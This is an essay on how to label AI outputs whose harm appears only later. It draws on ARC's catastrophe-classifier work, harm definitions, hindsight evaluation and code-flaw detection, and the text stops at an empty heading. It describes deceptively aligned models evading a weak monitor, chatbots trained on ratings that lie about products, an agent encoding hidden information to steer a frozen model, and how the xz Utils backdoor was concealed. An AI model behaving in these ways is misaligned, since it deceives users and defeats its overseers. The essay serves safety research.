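# Labeling AI outputs whose harm comes only through later events

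## The catastrophe classifier and the problem of delayed harm

A catastrophe classifier is a procedure for judging whether an AI system's output would lead to large-scale harm. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on having one, because a developer with a working classifier could measure how often a system produces catastrophic outputs and then train the system to produce fewer. Some outputs are obviously dangerous, but others look harmless at first and cause harm only through later events, such as an intruder finding a flaw in code the system wrote, or someone combining several answers that were harmless individually.

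The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, set out the problem in 2024 in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The running example is a powerful AI engineering assistant, M, that takes a project description, x, from a user and suggests an action, M(x). M is the judged model, the system whose outputs somebody wants to label. The classifier, C, which ARC calls a catastrophe detector, returns 1 if the suggested action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developer wants to know P(C(M(x))), the probability that C returns 1 when x is drawn at random from some distribution of project descriptions.

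ARC defines a behavior as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. It counts a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable rather than catastrophic. Most of the difficulty comes from defining catastrophes as events when C has to label a piece of text or a proposed action.

### Why a developer wants the probability

The common way to reduce this kind of risk is adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that produce catastrophic outputs, and the developer trains M until those inputs no longer do. ARC gives three reasons this can fail. Ordinary users will try inputs that the red team never thought of. Some users will search for bad inputs on purpose, with more resources than the red team had. And an intelligent system might avoid catastrophic behavior whenever it detects signs of training, then cause harm later. ARC calls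 such a system deceptively aligned.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. Suppose M produces a catastrophic output on one input in a billion. A red team that tries a million inputs from the same distribution has about one chance in a thousand of seeing such an output. Over a billion user requests, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. A million tests without a failure do little to distinguish a true rate of one in a billion from one in a trillion.

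So ARC wants to estimate the probability from the network's internal structure, without first finding an input that triggers the behavior. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system will almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive system will sometimes choose one deliberately and therefore have a much higher rate. The estimate can be rough because the developer only needs to detect that difference, not know the exact rate of accidents.

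ARC assumes that it would be too slow to run C on everything M produces and block whatever it flags, since C may take far longer to run than M does. Blocking can also be dangerous if M is handling a high-stakes situation and there is no safe action to fall back on.

### What C has to do

ARC asks that C have a reasonable chance of catching everything M might produce that people would consider a catastrophe, and that it be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers C. ARC says it does not know how to build such a classifier.

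The two requirements resemble the two standard measures of a classifier, though neither matches exactly. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags. ARC's first property sets an unusual requirement for recall, which can be low but must not be zero for any catastrophe that M might cause. A classifier that catches 99 percent of catastrophes but never catches the other 1 percent fails this requirement.

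Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, and it falls quickly when harm is rare. If one output in a million is catastrophic, and C catches every one of those but also flags one harmless output in ten thousand, then about 1 percent of its flags are correct. That is far too low for an alarm that human staff must respond to. ARC's second property allows more false alarms, because the developer can train M to avoid the outputs that C wrongly flags. A classifier that wrongly flagged every design involving high-pressure steam would still be good enough if the assistant could be useful without suggesting any.

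ARC's default construction uses a weaker AI system that the developers trust, M_weak, to examine what the stronger system suggests. M_weak gets four advantages to make up for being weaker:

- It has more time to think than M had, so it can go through each part of the action in detail.
- It can question M about what the parts are for, and check the answers against each other for inconsistencies.
- It can run separate experiments to verify M's claims and to look for side effects.
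- It can be conservative, and flag any part of the action that it does not understand.

### A small chance of detection and no chance at all

A simple formula shows how weak this arrangement can be before it stops working. Let p be the probability that M's output is catastrophic, r the recall of C, and f the probability that C flags a harmless output. For small p, the developer is estimating roughly pr + f.

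If a deceptive M has p of one in ten thousand and the classifier catches only one catastrophe in a thousand, then pr is one in ten million. If false alarms occur once in a billion outputs, the classifier flags the deceptive system's outputs about a hundred times as often as those of a benign system, for which p is close to zero. A developer who can estimate such small probabilities will see the difference and can train against it, which is why ARC can tolerate a weak classifier. In a related puzzle about a vault with sensors that a thief might tamper with, ARC suggests that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catching a skilled tamperer could be enough.

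False alarms can make this unreliable. With f at one in a million, the two systems differ by only about ten percent, which any modest error in the estimate will hide. ARC raises the possibility that M_weak wrongly flags some harmless actions, much as image classifiers mislabel specially altered images, and that benign systems sometimes produce such actions. If they do so more often than a deceptive system slips up, the estimate cannot distinguish the two.

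Zero recall is worse, because better estimation cannot fix it. If r is 0, then pr is 0 whatever p is, so the deceptive system gets the same number as the benign one. ARC describes how a difference in ability between M and M_weak could lead to this case. If M_weak has no chance of detecting some catastrophic actions, and M can tell which ones they are, then M could act catastrophically and still appear benign. Training would not help, because it would remove only the catastrophes that C can detect. ARC hopes to address this case with a method for distinguishing actions that look benign because they are benign from actions that M selected to look that way.

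### How delay produces the zero case

Delayed harm can reduce C's recall to zero even if M does nothing to evade C. C receives M(x) and, in a variant ARC allows, x as well. But whether harm follows often also depends on other facts, w, including who uses the output, what else they have, and what happens afterwards. If the same x and M(x) lead to catastrophe under one w and no harm under another, no function of x and M(x) can classify both cases correctly. If catastrophe is the rare case, a classifier is most accurate when it always labels such outputs "harmless". It will then be right nearly all the time but have zero recall on them.

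Three kinds of output raise the problem in different ways.

**Code with a subtle flaw.** A water utility asks the assistant for a login system. The system works and passes its tests, but it derives password-reset codes from the time of day. A year later an intruder figures this out, resets an engineer's password and reaches the controls for the pumps.

Someone asks about growing bacteria. Weeks later, the same person uses another account to ask about drying powders, and later still about the ventilation of large buildings. A textbook would answer any of these questions, but the danger comes from one person having all three answers and intending to use them.

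**Agent actions with delayed effects.** An AI agent, a system that can act on a computer as well as answer questions, is assigned to cut a hospital group's storage bill. It deletes old backups that nobody has opened for a year, and nothing goes wrong at first. Five months later, a cyberattack scrambles the live patient records, and the hospitals have no backups to restore them from.

ARC's four advantages do not help equally with these. Extra time helps a lot with the login system, because the flaw is in the code and a patient reader may find it. No amount of time spent on the answer about drying powders will reveal the other two questions. Interrogating M can expose a lie, but M has not lied if, as far as its records show, it answered three separate people. Experiments can test attacks on the login system before anybody installs it. They could also show that the hospitals would have nothing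 to restore from, if M_weak ran that test, but they cannot show whether an attack will come.

Conservative flagging trades precision for recall, but ARC's version may still miss delayed harm. Its rule is to flag what M_weak does not understand, and M_weak may understand the deletion of a file or a page of textbook microbiology perfectly well. A broader rule that flagged whatever might contribute to harm later would catch all three examples, but it would also flag a great deal of ordinary engineering, making it hard to find a useful M that almost never triggers C.

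Another possible remedy is to let C return a probability. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) mentions this option but keeps to 0 and 1 for simplicity. With probabilities, C could give the answer about drying powders a score of, say, one in ten million instead of exactly zero. But a benign assistant asked the same question would give the same answer and earn the same score. A developer might still learn something from the score about how risky the answer is, but could not use it to distinguish a benign system from a deceptive one, which is what ARC most wants from the estimate.

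To do better, C needs information about w. A world model can supply it by predicting what happens after somebody uses an output or an agent takes an action. Any such prediction has a horizon, which is how far ahead it extends, in time or in steps. Labels also have horizons, even when nobody states them. For example, deleting the backups was harmless at a horizon of one month but catastrophic at six months.

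### What has become of C since 2024

ARC's first experiments avoided the problem by making C trivial. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, also from 2024, defined the "catastrophe" as a small language model producing one particular next token (a word or fragment of a word). ARC used models of one, two and four layers and eight distributions of input text. For each distribution, it chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand, and it gave each estimation method as much computation as about 65,000 runs of the model. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token did best. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values did worse but still beat plain sampling. These interest ARC more because they don't need to find such an input.

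This is a clean test of estimation but not a test of labeling, since anyone can check whether a token appeared. ARC acknowledges that the behaviors people worry about probably involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world. It also sketches a way to make a vaguer property precise. "M writes buggy code" could be defined by asking GPT-4 whether M's output contains any bugs and checking whether the reply ends in YES. This makes the property computable, but it measures whether GPT-4 reports a bug, not whether the bug ever harms anyone.

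By 2025 the program had narrowed. ARC still started from a catastrophe classifier, C, which a developer might now build by combining several copies of GPT-5 into a system that investigates M's behavior at length. The developer would search for input distributions on which C flags M often, while training M so that C flags it less. ARC named two main obstacles. A smarter M could fool C, and even with a perfect C, nobody could compute the probability of catastrophe fast enough when catastrophes are rare. The post mostly sets aside the first obstacle and focuses on the second.

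Its central idea is the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any network architecture, some method can use the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. ARC expects such a method to do far better than sampling when the structure is rich. Suppose C flags an output only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a flag is then one in 10^18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while estimating the combined probability by sampling would take roughly 10^18.

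Two posts from 2026 show where C stands now. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, keeps the same pipeline of estimating the probability of catastrophic failure and then training the model to lower the estimate. C is now part of an ingredient called "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that scores model outputs "or perhaps states of the world". This choice matters a lot for delayed harm, because if the function scores states of the world, somebody has to say which states an output will lead to. The researcher calls this ingredient the most neglected part of the agenda. Much of the daily work concerns networks with random weights, on which ARC has launched a public contest with AIcrowd.

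ARC works in this order because it judged in 2024 that it was more likely to fail at finding estimation methods than at finding a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. That is a defensible bet for harms a careful examiner could recognize in the output. It looks weaker for the powder questions and the deleted backups, where a cleverer examiner would do little better with the same output.

The other post is Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return as executive director and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. ARC's plan is to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations, and train against the prediction. The catastrophe classifier reappears only in the comments, where a reader asks how the method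 would recognize that a chess-playing model has decided not to play well. Christiano answers that the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games. He then applies the idea to takeover attempts, proposing to estimate the chance that something would "look horribly wrong" if he investigated the incident. That probability should jump when M starts trying to take over.

This version of C handles delayed harm better because an investigation can examine the world as well as the output. But it misses whatever the investigator would miss, and Christiano concedes that this includes a takeover no investigation would notice. He proposes asking what a large investigation would find if people shut down all the AI systems and held it at the most damning moment. He thinks being able to answer such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, though he calls it "far from bulletproof". Another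 commenter objects to the whole approach, arguing that alignment researchers put the hard part of the problem into catastrophe detectors and similar abstractions so that the formal work can proceed without it. The commenter thinks no analysis of a network's internals can answer certain questions, including over what time horizon an outcome should count.

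## Choosing what the label means

Before looking at any output, a labeler has to settle four things: the time horizon, whether the label records harm that happened or harm that was likely, which alternative course of events to compare with, and how much added risk makes an output catastrophic. Two careful people who settle these differently will label the same output differently, even if both have the facts right.

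### Harm that happened and harm that was likely

Suppose AI agents at two hospital groups delete the same kind of old backups on the same day. Attackers later scramble the live records at one group but not the other. An outcome label records whether harm followed, so the deletion at the attacked group gets "harmful" and the other gets "harmless". A risk label records how likely harm was, given what anyone could have known when the agent acted. Both deletions get the same risk label, perhaps a 2 percent chance of losing the records within a year.

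The risk label is the better training target because the two agents did the same thing and their outcomes differed only by luck. When harm is common, outcome labels can still be used to estimate the risk. If thousands of hospitals made the same deletion, about 2 percent would lose their records, and that share would be the estimate. Catastrophes are so rare that the count is nearly always zero, which is a poor estimate of the risk.

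A risk label depends on what information the labeler has. A labeler who sees only the question about drying powders will rate the risk close to zero, while one who can link the question to the same person's other two accounts will rate it far higher. Both labels are correct given the information behind them, so a risk label should come with a note of what that information was.

### Harm compared with what

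Calling the deletion harmful means claiming that things would have gone better without it. Nobody can observe that other course of events, so assessing the claim requires a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation showing how it depends on the others and on outside factors taken as given. Three variables are enough for the hospital case. D is 1 if the agent deletes the backups, A is 1 if attackers scramble the live records, and L is 1 if the hospitals lose the records for good. The loss requires both events, so L = D × A.

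To work out what would have happened otherwise, a labeler keeps the outside factors as they were, sets one variable to a new value and recomputes the rest. The attack still comes, so A stays at 1. Setting D to 0 (no deletion) makes L equal 0, which means the records would have survived. The loss therefore depended on the deletion.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this kind of comparison into a formula. Let a be the action taken, y the outcome that followed, and U(y) how good that outcome is for the person affected. Let b be a default action that the labeler chooses for comparison, and Y_b the outcome that b would have led to. In the simple case where U depends only on the outcome, the harm is

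h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_b = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y*. The labeler goes through the outcomes that the default could have produced, weights each by its probability given what actually happened, and adds up only the shortfalls. Cases where the default would have turned out worse go into a matching formula for benefit.

This gives an outcome label that includes the amount of harm. Averaging h over all possible outcomes of a gives the expected harm before anyone acts, which is a risk label. One definition therefore covers both kinds of label, provided the labeler has the causal model.

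The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so 80 percent survive again. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, since everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without treatment. The survival rates are equal because treatment 2 also saves more patients who would otherwise have died, 40 percent of all patients compared with 30 percent for treatment 1.

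The two treatments would look the same in a trial that only counted survivors. If 50 percent of patients survive without treatment and 80 percent survive with it, the treatment could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives similar bounds for an AI system's own estimate of the harm its decisions do. Someone who watches the decisions and their results can narrow that estimate to a range but generally cannot determine it exactly. So even complete, immediate outcome data may not show how much harm an output did.

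This also affects training. Richens and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome will favor needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. They also applied their formula to a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect by only 2 percent.

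That calculation covered one action and one outcome, and it used a model fitted to data from randomized trials. The formula is only as accurate as its model, and nobody has comparable data or a comparable model for the people who might attack a hospital group.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the result with a default utility, meaning a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect, instead of with the result of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two things are true:

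- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The word "caused" has a technical meaning here. The labeler swaps the action for the alternative and may hold some other variables at their actual values. If the outcome then changes to the better one, the original action was a cause. A further condition excludes irrelevant events from the cause. Being able to hold other variables fixed matters most when somebody else also contributes to the harm.

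### When somebody else also contributes

Three months after the agent deletes the backups, a monitoring system warns the head of IT that none exist, and she decides not to pay for new ones. The attack comes two months later. Under both definitions, the agent's deletion is still harmful because the records would have survived without it. Her decision is also harmful if the hospitals could have expected her to buy new backups. Neither definition divides the loss between the two, and the deletion counts as harmful even though a human had the last chance to prevent the loss. Counting it suits a catastrophe classifier because delayed harm nearly always involves some later human mistake, and very few outputs would be labeled harmful if those mistakes excused them. A risk label made on the day of the deletion, however, has to include the chance that she ignores the warning.

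Suppose instead that if the agent had left the backups alone, an administrator would have deleted them a week later to save the same money. Let E be 1 if the administrator deletes them, so that E = 1 − D. The records are lost if the attack comes and either the agent or the administrator has deleted the backups. Setting D to 0 makes E equal 1, so the hospitals lose the records anyway, and the agent's harm under the basic formula is zero.

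Philosophers call this preemption, and most people think zero is the wrong answer. A thief who steals golf clubs has harmed their owner even if a second thief was waiting to take them. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a second formula that counts only the effects that travel along chosen paths in the model. The labeler leaves out the path from the agent to the administrator, so the administrator still deletes nothing and the agent's deletion counts as harmful again. Beckers and colleagues get the same answer without a second formula, because their definition of a cause already lets the labeler hold E at 0.

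The zero would be dangerous in practice. Suppose a hospital group uses a thousand copies of the same assistant, and any of them would have deleted the backups if the others had not. Under the basic formula, every copy gets a zero. The powder questions have a similar structure, where the textbook corresponds to the second thief.

The answer also depends on the time horizon. If the administrator would have deleted the backups after a year instead of a week, the agent's deletion changed the outcome of any attack within that year, but not of later attacks.

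Holding events fixed as they actually happened can also produce false alarms. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who sees one of his soldiers drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch the river. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier, who would have died either way. But if a labeler holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harm. Richens and colleagues think this is plainly wrong, though they are unsure whether the other group intended its definition for cases with several outcome variables.

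Beckers and colleagues object in turn that comparing an action with a default can miss harm. Suppose that deleting year-old backups is standard practice, and a labeler uses standard practice as the default. The agent did what the default prescribes, so its harm is zero even if the hospitals lose everything. Their own example is a doctor who follows the guidelines and a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. Their definition avoids the problem because it compares the outcome with a level of well-being, which the patient did not reach. Richens and colleagues would reply that the labeler chose the wrong default, and that a drug's harm should be measured by comparing it with no drug.

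The list of alternatives also matters. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver. Doing nothing would have injured him more. If those were the only two options, the car harmed him, but the harm can be excused because the alternative was worse. The driver says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right about his driving, adding that option removes the excuse.

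I expect the definition by Beckers and colleagues to be the safer starting point for labeling catastrophes, because developers can often correct for false alarms during training, but not for harm that the label never records. The labeler still has much to choose, including the default. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about the default, Richens and colleagues leave it to whoever applies the formula, and neither group gives a general rule for choosing it.

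### A negligible risk, a billion times over

Suppose a certain kind of output raises the probability of a catastrophe from 1 in a billion to 3 in a billion. Nearly anyone would ignore that increase in a single decision, but if the system produces a billion such outputs, the expected number of catastrophes rises from one to three. A labeler who looked at the outputs one at a time would pass them all.

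A threshold on the ratio would catch this output, which triples the risk, but it would also catch one that raised the risk from one to three in a trillion trillion, an increase too small to matter at any volume. A better threshold is based on the total number of expected extra catastrophes a developer will accept. If that total is 0.01 over a billion outputs, each output can add a risk of at most 1 in 100 billion, and this one adds 200 times that. The limit gets stricter as use grows, so the same text could be labeled acceptable from a research prototype and catastrophic from a product with a billion users.

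Adding up expected harm also hides how the harm is spread. A billion outputs could cause two separate disasters, or they could share one flaw that has a 2 in a billion chance of making all of them fail together. The expected number of disasters is two in both cases. Beckers and colleagues doubt that summing harms weighted by their probabilities is always right when many people are at risk, and a labeler might reasonably want to treat these two cases differently.

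Outcome labels are of little use at these rates, for the same reason that a red team's million tests are of little use. Even after a billion outputs, the developer might have only three catastrophes to examine, and about one of them would have happened anyway. From the rates alone, the developer can conclude only that each catastrophe has at least a two-in-three chance of being due to the output.

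### Why waiting for outcomes fails

Waiting for outcomes is an unacceptable way to label catastrophes, because the first positive label requires a catastrophe to happen. A developer could try to learn from smaller harms instead, but waiting for them would make the data unreliable.

If harm appears after an exponentially distributed delay that averages four years, the share of harmful outputs whose harm has appeared after t years is 1 − e^(−t/4). That is 22 percent after one year, 39 percent after two and 71 percent after five. After ten years, the harm from 8 percent has yet to appear. The four-year average is only an illustration, though researchers have measured how long real software flaws last.

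If 1,000 of a million outputs will eventually cause harm, and 221 have done so after one year, the other 779 will be labeled harmless at that point. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly would have a true recall of 22 percent, but a developer who tested it against the same labels would measure 100 percent. If the system had produced the outputs steadily through the year instead of all at the start, only about 115 of the 1,000 would have caused harm by the end of the year.

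A developer who knows how long the delays are can correct the total by dividing the 221 harms counted in the first year by 0.221, the share expected by then, which gives 1,000. The developer still can't tell which outputs are the missing 779. Early data are also a poor guide to the delays, since a count of 221 after one year would also fit about 256 harmful outputs with an average delay of six months.

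A record of no harm so far is also less useful than it seems. If the delay before harm is exponential with a mean of four years, a harmful output that has done nothing for five years will still take another four years, on average, to cause harm. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model that produced it.

### Judging before and after the fact

Once the later events have happened, someone still has to decide whether the result was good or bad. In hindsight evaluation, the people living with the results make that decision. They have the large advantage of knowing what happened, but the action they are judging may have influenced them.

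An AI system could advise a government for ten years and gradually persuade officials and voters that nobody needs to oversee AI systems. They might afterwards rate its advice as excellent. Training the system on those ratings would reward it for any future in which people approve of its advice, and changing people's minds can be easier than improving their lives.

In foresight evaluation, people judge the predicted results of an action before anyone takes it. They can reject a plan if the forecast shows contented voters who have given up oversight. The prediction can still come from a model that learned from past outcomes, because the safeguard depends on who judges the results.

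Evaluators can end up relying on hindsight again. If the predicted future is full of unfamiliar technology and customs, they may not understand it and may simply ask whether its inhabitants seem happy. The same problem arises if the prediction consists of reports that people in that future would write, because anyone who reads only the reports has to trust their writers. Camera footage of how those people live is harder to distort through persuasion alone. One proposed remedy is to have people in each year judge only the next year, so that nobody has to assess a very distant world.

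Experiments with shopping chatbots show that immediate judgments can be influenced too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which they usually give straight away. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which people see a simulated outcome before they rate the answer.

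In the paper's main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the customer has to ask about them. A purchase that fails the customer's requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best score is 1. For training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for each type of task.

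Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbots to mislead. One told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when neither did. In one set of runs, the simulated customers' average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true score of their purchases fell to −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight gave a satisfaction of only 0.41 but a true score of 0.18. The true score was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the larger one.

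The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

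| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were barely different for a chatbot that misled people and one that served them well. The misleading chatbot's ratings had no significant correlation with the true score, and one additional fact lowered its average rating by more than a point.

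This is good evidence that a label based on first impressions can be systematically wrong, at least when the system has trained on those impressions. It is much weaker evidence about hindsight over years. The participants learned one checkable fact about a purchase they had not really made, only a few minutes later, and nothing in between had changed what they wanted. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more adaptive simulation.

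They also prove that judging after enough steps comes very close to judging the whole future. The proof assumes that each step counts for less than the one before and that there is a limit to how bad any step can be. If each year counts for 10 percent less than the last, a disaster fifty years away counts for about half a percent of one today. The result therefore can't be relied on if a catastrophe label is meant to count that disaster in full.

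An experiment in *MONA* (2025) shows how an AI agent can exploit simulated outcomes. The method trains the agent one step at a time and uses an overseer's approval to account for later consequences. In one variant, the approval came from a simulation, called a rollout, in which a second, frozen model finished the task and the final score served as the approval. The agent quickly learned to exploit the frozen model. In a task about loan applications, it encoded each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. *MONA* concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

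The two results are compatible if the important difference is whether the judged model can influence what determines its score. The simulated customers read the chatbot's claims, but whether a television had 8K resolution was fixed in a table that the chatbot could not change. In the loan task, the score came through a model that the agent could steer with its wording. In the deleted-backups example, the judged model would have less influence over a simulation that checks whether the hospitals can restore their records than over one that measures whether the administrators are satisfied.

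## Labeling code with subtle flaws

Anyone labeling the water utility's login system has to determine whether the code contains a flaw and whether that flaw would lead to a catastrophe. The labeler can often find the flaw from the code and its specification alone. To predict a catastrophe, the labeler also needs to know where the code runs, who relies on it and who finds the flaw. If the same login system protected a chess club's newsletter, a break-in would harm hardly anyone.

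A code flaw can serve as a surrogate, a fact that stands in for a later outcome, because a labeler can look for it as soon as the assistant writes the code. The procedure has five steps, each of which can miss flaws: to write a specification, run automated tools, have people or models review the code, prove important properties where possible, and assess exposure, meaning who could reach the flaw and what they could do with it.

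### Writing the specification

A specification states what a program must and must not do. A draft for the login system might require that each reset code work for only one account and expire after fifteen minutes. The flawed system meets both requirements, but the draft omits a third, that nobody else can guess the code. When a code is derived from the time of day in seconds, an intruder who requests the reset can find it in about ten guesses, because they know the time to within a few seconds.

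Developers often rely on tests instead of a full specification, and tests can leave out a lot. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defense research agency DARPA held in August 2025. Systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, finding and repairing flaws in widely used open-source software, including 63 that the organizers had planted.

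In a separate experiment, the researchers gave two simpler AI coding agents each planted flaw and an input that triggered it, and asked for a repair. A repair passed the automatic checks if the program still built, the input no longer triggered the flaw and the project's tests succeeded. Two experts then read the repairs that had passed and judged 20 of 53 wrong for one agent and 26 of 57 for the other. Some repairs cut off an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause, and one stopped a crash but gave the edges of images the wrong colors. Both agents used a model from early 2025. Newer models may do better, but the same kinds of mistake would still pass the checks.

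### Static analysis and Rice's theorem

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. A typical tool traces each value that comes from a user and reports any that reaches a database command unchecked. These tools find only the patterns their makers thought of, and a reset code based on the clock may match none of them.

Static-analysis tools also raise false alarms. The competition's organizers sent the teams 13 static-analysis alerts, of which 8 were real and 5 false. The best system judged 10 correctly, only 2 more than it would have by calling every alert real. Three teams relied mainly on finding an input that triggered the reported flaw. They never labeled an alert false, because finding such an input can confirm an alert but failing to find one doesn't show that the alert is false.

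A perfect tool is impossible because of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a certain property in their behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever opens the utility's pumps without a password. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P in isolation and opens the pumps without a password if P finishes. The new program has the flaw exactly when P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

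The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. A tool can still flag every program it cannot prove safe, which catches all flaws of the kind it looks for but produces false alarms. People can also work out whether one particular program, such as this login system, is safe. Or a developer can train the assistant to write in a restricted style that a checker can fully analyze, and flag everything else. ARC's requirements for a catastrophe classifier allow this, provided the assistant remains useful.

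### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that make it crash. Developers usually combine it with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory or breaks certain other rules. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so anyone can reproduce the crash, and false alarms are rare.

Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer on the planted flaws three times, for up to six hours per target each time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. It caught 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs needed inputs with a complicated structure. Fuzzing is also less effective when a program compresses or encodes its input before reaching the flaw, since a random change rarely survives those steps in a useful form. It also misses any flaw that causes no visible failure, such as the one in the utility's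 login system, which would accept the intruder's guess without crashing.

The teams' systems added language models, which can work out what input a program expects. Together, the systems found 22 of the 29 planted flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Of those, 15 were in challenges where the system was given the lines that had recently changed. People labeling an assistant's output often also know which code is new.

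The teams found 86 percent of the planted flaws, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA. (An earlier count in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the total at 70 flaws instead of 63, which gives 77 percent.) The 86 percent figure is the combined recall of seven systems on flaws that the organizers could trigger with a known input. Zhang and colleagues say the challenges did not mainly reward solving exceptionally hard problems. They also count 25 real flaws that the systems found, but nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

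### What reviewers of xz Utils could see

Human reviewers can notice problems that no tool has a rule for, but they usually examine only part of what goes into a program. In 2024 an attacker exploited this to hide a backdoor in xz Utils. Nearly 30,000 packages for the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux use this compression software, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the backdoor let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in.

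Reviewers of the public source code could see two new compressed files among the test data. One had "corrupt" in its name, which is normal in a compression project because developers need to test how the software handles damaged files. The two files held most of the backdoor in disguised form. A suspicious reviewer might have noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) points out that the attackers avoided putting the backdoor directly into the C code, where it would have been obvious.

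The reviewers could not see the instruction that set off the unpacking of these files, because it was not in the public repository. Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that it appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributors download and build. To find it in advance, the reviewers would have had to compare the archives with the repository.

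Testing would probably have missed it too. The build process added the backdoor only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package for Linux on ordinary 64-bit PC processors, and the backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher or a reverse engineer, found it because logins had become slow. In one measurement, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

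*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the first malicious change to January 22, 2024, and the release of version 5.6.0 to February 24. Debian went back to an older version 33 days later. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. An outcome label would therefore record little harm, but a risk label assigned on the day of the release should have been very high.

OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, used the xz Utils compression library only indirectly, and only on some Linux distributions. Debian and several other distributors had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages services on Linux, and systemd's library depends on the compression library. A reviewer who did not know about that modification could not have judged the exposure from xz Utils alone.

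*Wolves in the Repository* also finds that the attacker's activity was hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic contributor. An AI assistant that writes good code nearly all the time would present the same difficulty.

Examining the compiled program can reveal flaws that aren't visible in the source code. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-5 to compare compiled versions of the compression library from before and after the attack, and GPT-5 correctly flagged the difference as malicious. But the attack was already famous, so GPT-5 may have learned about it in training.

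### Review by models

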